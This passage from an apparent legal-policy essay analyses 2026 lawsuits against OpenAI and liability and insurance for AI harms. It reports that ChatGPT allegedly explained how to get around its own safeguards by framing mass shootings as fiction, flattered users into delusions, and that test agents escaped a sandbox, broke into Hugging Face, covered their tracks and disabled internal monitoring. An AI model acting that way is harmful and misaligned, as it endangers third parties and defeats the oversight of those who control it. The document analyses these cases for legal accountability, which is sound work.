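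OpenAI has mainly argued so far that the cases are in the wrong country. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's, as Weichel reported. Within days the province sued in San Francisco, which makes it harder to argue that respect for British Columbia requires a trial in the province.

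The choice between a Canadian and an American court could matter more to both sides than any question about AI. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap, adjusted for inflation, is still below C$500,000. Punitive damages in Canada are also rare and usually modest. An American jury could award a child with Gebala's injuries far more.

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, mental health support and a new school to replace the one the province is demolishing. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services, so the claim for emergency response costs may fail. The province also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it detects and responds to threats of violence. Thirty witnesses to the shooting had sued a few weeks earlier. Premier David Eby said they sued because OpenAI had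 walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep them secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, among other things. Corley noted that the province wanted the logs public and that the police had not asked for secrecy. She set the release for December 8 but withheld the conversations about making weapons and explosives.

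Her order does not decide liability, and she has apparently not yet ruled on the motions to dismiss. But she wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. *Mother Jones* reported this fall that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had helped her improve a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made. If the logs match this report, OpenAI will have to defend ChatGPT's responses as well as its own failure to call the police. Jurors would not need expert testimony to see what is wrong with a chatbot explaining how to get around its own safeguards.

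### Florida State University

The plaintiffs in Florida cannot cite a banned account. OpenAI says it identified the gunman's account only after the April 2025 attack, and that it then gave information to the police. The plaintiffs' suits therefore depend much more on ChatGPT's design.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued in May 2026. Others followed, including a survivor, Reese Gourley, in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). State authorities say ChatGPT told the gunman when and where on campus he would find the most victims and which gun and ammunition to use. According to PBS, they also say it told him that an attack gets more attention if children are involved. A *Mother Jones* reporter who obtained the chat logs says ChatGPT gave the gunman tactical advice just before he opened fire.

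Joshi claims negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason. Battery is an unusual claim here because it normally requires an intention to touch or harm somebody, and nobody suggests that OpenAI intended her husband to be shot. The design claim is more plausible. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" between the gunman's questions, or that OpenAI never designed it to.

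OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that a chatbot maker isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These arguments support each other. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let product claims proceed over defects in an app but not over the ideas and expressions in it, so even her ruling would help OpenAI if the court accepts that facts alone did the harm. The judges in these cases are free to disagree with Conway because she sits in a different federal district in Florida.

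The argument about facts needs some limit, because an accurate recipe for nerve gas is also factual information. But it has some merit when the fact is what time of day a student union is busy. Thousands of students could innocently ask that, and holding a developer liable for answering them would be absurd.

Joshi's lawyers need the court to look at the whole conversation, because a question about crowds becomes alarming after questions about ammunition and about how the news covers shootings. ChatGPT received all of these questions, whereas a librarian who answered one would probably never hear the others. The plaintiffs could therefore plausibly propose a system that looks for such patterns as a reasonable alternative design, but they will have to show that it would have flagged this gunman without also flagging crime novelists and worried parents.

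### The stalking victim

A woman suing as Jane Doe says she warned OpenAI herself. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a San Francisco state court on April 9, says that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. The model allegedly agreed, told him that powerful people were watching him, and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". It also produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about Doe, including one that scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26 percent. He sent some of this material to her family, friends and colleagues.

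On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day. The next day it told him it had made a mistake and restored his access. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI by name and described what he was doing. An employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she never heard from the company again, and that the man later sent her death threats, including one that ChatGPT had encoded for him. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and with communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

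All of this is Doe's account, and she concedes in the complaint that she has not seen his chat logs. Her lawyers reconstructed events from the reports he sent her and emails to OpenAI that he copied her on.

OpenAI could plausibly say that the August flag was a false alarm. The man was writing obsessively about breathing and suffocation, and a weapons filter might have flagged that by mistake. In that case, the flag was unrelated to the danger he posed. The November report is much harder to dismiss, because it named the user, the victim and the abuse.

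Doe's claims include negligent entrustment, and her warning about one particular man fits that claim better than anything in the Florida State lawsuits. Her injury makes the case harder, though, because she describes panic attacks, sleeplessness and thoughts of suicide, and courts are more cautious about compensating distress when the plaintiff has no physical injury. A company that ignores such a warning may therefore owe little if the stalker only makes threats. Doe also wants the court to order OpenAI to act on reports of abuse and to warn people identified in its records as targets. Such an order might do more for future victims than her damages would.

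### When the model feeds the delusion

Doe alleges that a stalker misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT helped make him a stalker. Two suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut rest almost entirely on the second kind of allegation.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in the home they shared and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in a California state court that December. His estate filed a separate suit in federal court, which a judge has refused to put on hold. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs for months, agreeing that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

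From the mother's side, this looks like misuse, because she was a bystander killed by a user. OpenAI can argue that his crime was an intervening cause. But Soelberg doesn't seem to have asked ChatGPT to help him commit a crime. The chats he posted online before his death contained no discussion of killing anybody, so a filter for violent requests might have found nothing to block. If the allegations are true, the failure was the model's habit of agreeing with him, which neither OpenAI nor a healthy user would want.

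That makes the intervening-cause defense much weaker. A model that confirms a paranoid man's belief that his mother is poisoning him creates a risk that he will hurt her, so it is hardly surprising if he does. OpenAI would also have trouble claiming that it never noticed this tendency. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that Soelberg and Doe's stalker allegedly used, because the update made the model too flattering.

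Causation is the harder question. The estate of Soelberg's mother must show that he probably would not have killed her without ChatGPT's encouragement. But he was mentally ill, people had paranoid delusions about their families long before chatbots existed, and neither he nor his mother is alive to testify.

His mother's estate can treat Soelberg as a wrongdoer who shares the blame with OpenAI, since mental illness is generally no defense in tort, but his own estate has to persuade a jury that he was a victim of the product. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the crime, which suggests that OpenAI would bear a larger share of the fault here than it would for helping somebody who had already decided to kill. However, the participants were judging a story about hacked bank accounts, not a killing.

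### Florida's own suit

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office covers mass shootings, suicides, children's addiction to the chatbot and the loss of users' critical thinking. It relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, the doctrine that lets a government sue over a condition that harms the community. It makes no negligence or product liability claim over any particular death.

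The consumer claim avoids much of what makes the private suits difficult. Florida says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, including for teenagers, when it wasn't. The state can prove that without showing that ChatGPT caused the Florida State shooting or that OpenAI could have foreseen it. But a company can also stop deceiving customers by making its advertisements more modest, which is much cheaper than making its product safer.

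The nuisance claim would do more to change the product, because a court that found a nuisance could order OpenAI to abate it. Courts disagree about whether nuisance law extends to claims like this one. States and cities sued opioid makers for nuisance and won large settlements, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

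Florida, Doe and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also want to hold Altman personally liable. An executive is liable for torts in which he personally takes part, so they can sue him without piercing the corporate veil, but they need evidence that he made the decisions himself. This is why the claim that he overruled his own staff matters so much in Tumbler Ridge.

### What the suits could cost

According to Florida's complaint, investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. If OpenAI lost forty suits over Tumbler Ridge and paid an average of $50 million in each, it would pay $2 billion in total, less than a quarter of one percent of that value. The $50 million average is a generous assumption, because the plaintiffs include witnesses as well as bereaved parents.

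Gebala's complaint compares OpenAI with Ford, which kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s although its engineers had warned that the fuel tank could burst into flames in a rear-end collision. It alleges that fixing ChatGPT's dangerous features would cost OpenAI "hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation". This implies that compensation alone would never persuade OpenAI to fix them and that only enormous punitive damages would. The Pinto litigation gives little reason to expect awards that large. In the best-known case, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages and the judge cut it to $3.5 million.

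The complaint may well exaggerate the cost of a safer chatbot, and some of the precautions at issue are cheap anyway. In both Tumbler Ridge and Doe's case, software flagged the user and people then decided what to do. A hundred more reviewers at $200,000 each would cost OpenAI $20 million a year. If missing an attacker costs the company $2 billion, the reviewers would pay for themselves by preventing one such attack in a century. So even fairly weak liability could justify better reviews, lasting bans and a call to the police, while leaving the chatbot's basic design alone.

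### Did OpenAI change because of the suits?

OpenAI has made or promised several changes that resemble what the plaintiffs want. The dates are the best available evidence of why.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT | Adam Raine's parents had sued over his suicide in August |
| "Several months" before February 26, 2026 | Looser criteria for telling the police about a user | Unclear, because OpenAI has not given the date |
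| February 26, 2026 | Promises of direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return | Press reports about the banned account, and a meeting with Canadian ministers on February 24 |
| April 28, 2026 | Public statement on how it handles violence | A criminal investigation in Florida; the first Tumbler Ridge suits came the next day |

The February promises look mostly like a response to publicity and politicians. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, Canadian leaders summoned the company after reporters revealed that it had banned the shooter without telling anybody. A headline in The Logic says the federal government threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting and two months before Edelson PC's suits. In it, O'Leary credits the ministers with persuading the company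 to do more, but would probably have said so to ministers in any case.

The order of events doesn't rule out liability as a cause. Deterrence is supposed to work before anybody sues, and OpenAI's lawyers must have expected suits once news of the banned account came out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which says the company trains ChatGPT to notice when a conversation moves toward threats, was published a day before the suits were filed. That may be a coincidence, or the company may have wanted to publish its response first.

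OpenAI's parental controls are somewhat better evidence that a lawsuit worked, because they arrived a month after the Raines sued. But the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and the Raines' story was widely reported. The effect of a suit is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity it attracts. One could compare OpenAI with rivals that faced the same political pressure but weren't sued, though those rivals would also know that they might be sued next.

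OpenAI also faces a criminal investigation, a threat that insurance and settlements can't remove. Florida's attorney general opened it over the Florida State shooting and, according to TechSpot, later widened it to include a second case. Prosecutors in that case say a man suspected of killing two University of South Florida students had used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The investigation began before most of the civil suits, so it is another possible reason for anything the company did after April.

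OpenAI may also not have made all the changes it promised. Global News asked the company exactly when it had loosened its criteria for calling the police and did not get an answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review old cases and report any that met the new standard, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, which covered the talks in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. British Columbia now alleges that Altman never followed through on the reforms he promised.

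Lawsuits can help here because a judge can order a company to produce documents long after ministers have moved on. The date of the new criteria could become important evidence. Federal courts generally don't let jurors treat a safety improvement made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage improvements, but the rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury. O'Leary's phrase "several months" suggests that OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, the families can ask why nobody checked the accounts it had already banned.

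Liability could also push OpenAI to report too many people. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the company wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive more than 9,000 false reports in a week. Someone who gets a visit from the police over a short story is much less likely to sue successfully than the parents of a murdered child, so a company that thinks only about damages will give too little weight to the harm false reports do.

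A cheaper way for a developer to reduce the risk of a suit like Gebala's would be to stop reading users' messages, because without reviewers there would be no staff recommendation for executives to reject. This concern is similar to Ramakrishnan's worry about testing.

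## Lawsuits over what the model itself did

In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, people who say ChatGPT drove them into delusions and families of users who killed themselves are suing OpenAI in California. In most of these cases, OpenAI has no criminal to blame, as it does for the deaths in Tumbler Ridge. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped twelve of the suits for joint handling (*Order Re*, 2026).

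The best known of these lawsuits is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that it discouraged him from turning to them and gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

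When ChatGPT answers a user's question about methods, it is doing what the user wants, and the obvious precaution is a better filter. But the plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT flattered users and agreed with whatever they believed, which is a different kind of failure.

### Flattery as a design defect

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it comes largely from training. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The model therefore learns to please users as well as inform them, even when they would be better off hearing they are wrong.

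Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's computers. He repeatedly asked whether he was imagining things, and ChatGPT told him he wasn't. Brooks wanted the truth, and OpenAI presumably didn't want to deceive him, so this was misalignment. It was a mild form, because the model was doing roughly what its training had rewarded rather than working toward some hidden goal.

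The plaintiffs describe the model's sycophancy as an ordinary design defect. Their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court lists "heightened sycophancy", humanlike mannerisms and a memory that stores intimate details among the features that they say made users dependent on ChatGPT. Seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If OpenAI knew this and accepted it because flattered users keep talking, the flattery was bad for users but not something the company was trying to avoid. Jurors would find that easier to follow than a story about a model developing a behavior that nobody chose. The truth may be somewhere in between, since OpenAI probably didn't set out to make the model flatter users but did choose to reward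 answers that people approved of.

OpenAI has admitted part of this. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, quotes the company's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The statement was about the update that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025. The company later explained that the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good.

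Victims of misalignment usually struggle to identify a safer design. Here the previous version of the model was a safer design than the update, and OpenAI could restore it within days. This doesn't help the Raines much, because Adam died two weeks before the update came out. They have to show that the earlier version was also too eager to agree, and that a less agreeable one would probably have saved him.

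National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the further difficulty that nobody programs a language model's individual answers. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses some words over others. This seems a bigger obstacle for a strange failure that happens once than for flattery, which happens constantly. An expert could train two versions of a model, giving user ratings less weight in one, and count how often each agrees with a delusional user. The jury could compare those counts without knowing how either version works inside.

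In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability. Judges in California have disagreed about whether social media is a product. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge considered whether each disputed feature resembled a product. Under the federal judge's approach, ChatGPT's memory might well qualify. Flattery is harder to classify because it consists only of words, and the ruling in *Garcia* did not cover the ideas that a chatbot expresses.

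The February order left these questions open and paused the cases, including any further argument over whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a new judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines and the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose suit over her murder is also one of the twelve, opposed it, possibly because they feared their cases would have to wait for the others. In May the National Law Review still listed the product question, the First Amendment and Section 230 among the issues ahead.

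These suits could do more to deter harm than most suits by a company's own customers. Customers usually abandon a product that hurts them, but many people like a flattering chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Market pressure therefore pushed the company in the wrong direction. OpenAI can also afford to pay for injuries of this size, so the threat of damages is credible. Research that reduces flattery might also help with more dangerous misalignment, since both can arise when training rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants.

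### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers so that it could measure how good they were at hacking. It confined them to a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but they got out. According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, might have the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

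On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an attack on Hugging Face in which about 700 escaped OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and for weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

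The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has also sued OpenAI. It alleges that the company took a compromised part of its test system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came later that week. If this is right, OpenAI had noticed a problem in time to prevent the attack.

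According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI says that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that most of the incidents had little or no effect on anyone. Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar attacks by their own models. Those reports are some evidence that careful companies have the problem too, but they aren't much of a defense, because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. Learned Hand reasoned this way in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tugs carried radios.

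### Penalties without damages

California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It seeks court orders, civil penalties, the return of any money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the practices it is challenging, but not damages for anyone's injury. Florida's suit over ChatGPT does seek damages and includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

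Like Florida's consumer claim, California's unfair competition claim doesn't depend on any particular injury, and the state can use OpenAI's safety assurances, which it calls misleading. California's new frontier AI law would have been less useful because, according to KQED, it requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

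The penalties could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each defendant, they would owe a total of $400,000, the cost of employing two safety reviewers for a year at $200,000 each. But a judge might count violations differently.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
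|---|---|---|
| An incident in which OpenAI lost control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A person who read a misleading safety claim (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

There is some precedent for the third method. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted misleading brochures and other communications separately, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties. But judges can set the penalty below the maximum, and they probably wouldn't fine OpenAI billions of dollars for a few blog posts. A penalty based on the number of readers would also depend on how widely OpenAI had advertised its safety, which has little to do with how dangerous its tests were.

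Counting incidents has a different drawback, because a fixed price per incident gives a company one more reason not to look for them.

The claim for profits might be worth much more than the penalties. It could cover only the money OpenAI saved by not monitoring its agents properly, or it could include earnings from every model it tested this way, though most of those earnings presumably have nothing to do with careless testing.

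### Public nuisance and court orders

A public nuisance must interfere with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river, so a break-in at one company doesn't obviously qualify. The state therefore emphasizes the danger to everyone else, arguing that a future escape could threaten almost any service that relies on a computer or the internet. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objecting to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

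Nuisance law has some room for this argument. Courts have long been willing to treat gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it explodes and injures anyone. California's courts have also been fairly receptive to nuisance suits against companies. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, and the companies later settled for $305 million. More recently, a judge seemed ready to let Los Angeles County sue the gaming platform Roblox for nuisance over sexual predators, according to Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit*.

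However, OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed its tests, whereas lead paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it. In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It had its own reasons to make these changes, because its agents had also broken into its own systems. California replies that the danger continues, citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

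A court order has a large advantage over damages because OpenAI would have to obey it before a catastrophe, whether or not the company could pay for one. Other states have asked for more drastic measures. A coalition of 15 demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. One of them, Florida, asked a court in September to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

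To issue and enforce the order, a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires and then check that OpenAI was doing it. That is a regulator's job, and most judges lack the staff and expertise for it. The order would also bind only OpenAI, although its competitors would probably pay attention.

### Who could sue for damages?

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that he didn't plan to sue. He instead wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued partly because Hugging Face, for what he called "structural reasons", was still not acting. He didn't specify them, but a company whose business depends on AI developers using its platform might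 well prefer not to sue one of the largest.

It isn't clear how much Hugging Face could recover. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customers' models or data. Most of its loss was therefore probably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, which negligence law often doesn't cover. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover income they lost because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a better case because the agents attacked its own computers, but it might still need to show that the attack damaged something.

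Hugging Face could also claim trespass, arguing that the agents did far more to its computers than the unwanted emails did to Intel's in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Reddit has sued Anthropic for trespass over the use of Reddit's content, and a federal judge ruled that copyright law doesn't displace the claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. But Reddit's complaint is about deliberate conduct, and nobody suggests that OpenAI meant its models to attack Hugging Face.

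California's computer crime statute fits the loss much better. It lets the owner of a computer system recover what it reasonably spends to find out whether an intruder altered or damaged anything, but only if the intruder acted knowingly.

LASST is trying to get around this in its own suit by alleging that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It also relies on AB 316, which stops OpenAI from arguing that the models acted autonomously but doesn't relieve a plaintiff of having to prove knowledge. LASST quotes a finding by METR that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A court might treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but whether it would do the same for software is an open question. The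 answer could decide many future cases about misaligned agents.

LASST also has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the break-in. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the Unfair Competition Law after diverting staff time to oppose the insurer's policy. LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. Among other things, the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" gaining access to other people's computers. OpenAI could probably accept that part without changing its tests, since it denies having known about the attack.

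The owners of the five datasets could sue too, but they would need to show that the intrusion caused them a loss. An investor would have to show that the intrusion lowered the value of their shares.

Product liability would not help these people much, because OpenAI was running the attacking models only for its own tests. KQED reports that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable, unreleased model. A plaintiff could argue that the GPT-5.6 Sol sold to customers had the same dangerous tendencies. But the copies that attacked Hugging Face were running without the filters that customers' copies have, so OpenAI could reply that it sells a different, safer product. The better claim is negligence, on the ground that OpenAI ran a dangerous experiment carelessly.

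### The price of a near miss

Weil's punitive damages could be far larger than these remedies. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Hugging Face spent $2 million responding to the break-in and could recover all of it. Suppose also that a jury found that testing models this way carried a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would have OpenAI pay the expected cost of that risk, $100 million, in punitive damages. That equals the value of the computing power Delangue asked for and is 250 times the $400,000 penalty. Because it is 50 times Hugging Face's loss, a court applying the Supreme Court's usual limits might cut it to $18 million.

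Weil's formula gives more weight to injuries when preventing them would also reduce the larger risk. The break-in is a good candidate for that extra weight because better isolation and closer monitoring would help against both small and large escapes, though they might help less against a model that had learned to defeat the monitoring. The main obstacle is that Hugging Face would have to sue. If it is the only victim with a substantial loss and it prefers to negotiate, no jury will estimate the risk.

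Hanson's formula would produce a far larger award. The case would meet five of his eight conditions: the models acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks, tried to cover their tracks, took data that belonged to others and, if California is right, escaped careless monitoring. With the numbers from the clinical trial example, where M is $10 million and F is 4, OpenAI would owe $12 million × 1,024, or about $12 billion. If a court also found that the agents had fought OpenAI for control when they broke into its own systems, the award would rise to about $49 billion. OpenAI would therefore have a strong reason to dispute that finding, even for years.

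## Insurers, company filings and other dangerous industries

Under Hanson's formula, OpenAI would owe about $12 billion for the Hugging Face break-in. Whether the threat of damages that large would deter a developer depends on whether it could pay them, which can be determined only from its accounts.

### Could the developers pay?

In late 2025 Trout examined the developers' finances to see which could survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several policies. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, so a $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of it.

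| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Trout's view of a $20 billion judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Could almost certainly pay |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; backed by Elon Musk | More likely to pay than the other startups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear, since it would need new money from investors |
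| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Probably insolvent unless it could raise more |
| Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Valued at about $1 billion to $13 billion | Probably insolvent |

The startups look weak partly because much of their value is in their staff. A bankrupt company's creditors can sell its chips and buildings, but its staff can leave, and California doesn't enforce the non-compete clauses that might stop them from joining a rival.

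The conclusion about Anthropic is already out of date. The company filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to pay a $20 billion claim six times over. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for its own offering. That is nearly three times the figure Trout used. xAI is now part of SpaceX. None of the leading American developers still looks judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim, though many smaller ones probably are.

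Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover 13 percent of a $1 trillion claim, and victims might get less. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If it went bankrupt, suppliers would demand compensation for the broken contracts. If their claims came to $300 billion and ranked equally with the victims' claim, the victims would get about $101 billion, or 10 percent of their claim.

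Shareholders have far more to lose than the company's cash. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives a reported target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) mentions investors discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The $300 million precaution in the earlier example is worth its cost once a company could lose $300 billion, so Anthropic's shareholders should want it to take that precaution. But victims can't collect damages from market value the company has already lost. Lawsuits may also add little to this incentive, because a loss of customers or a government order could destroy the company's value without one.

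Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much as judgment-proofness does. Although this is an intuition about two men, developers' finances since then support his conclusion for harms of about $20 billion, but not for the largest harms, which his benchmark leaves out because no commercial insurer would cover them.

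### What insurance policies cover

Few policies mention AI. According to Trout, a developer's insurance against professional errors might pay if its agent wrote faulty code or made a payment it shouldn't have. General liability insurance might pay if an agent built into a physical product injured somebody. Courts usually read an unclear policy in the policyholder's favor, so insurance brokers expect policies to cover most of the small AI losses seen so far.

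Insurers are now making their policies clearer, mostly by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, has written generative AI exclusions that they can attach to general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any use or development of AI. A restaurant with a chatbot could manage with that exclusion, but an AI developer would have almost no coverage left. Some of these exclusions may be precautionary, as AIG asked for permission to use AI exclusions but had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

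Insurers are cautious partly because they don't know how often AI losses happen or how large they are. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents to provide that data. It also recommends preparing a federal backstop for losses that strike many policyholders at once.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and that each has a 1 percent chance a year of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $250 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a flaw in it causes all of them a total loss once a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $10 billion in a single year. Misalignment seems more likely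 than everyday fraud to cause such simultaneous losses, since criminals mostly find their victims a few at a time, but a new jailbreak that spread online could also cause them.

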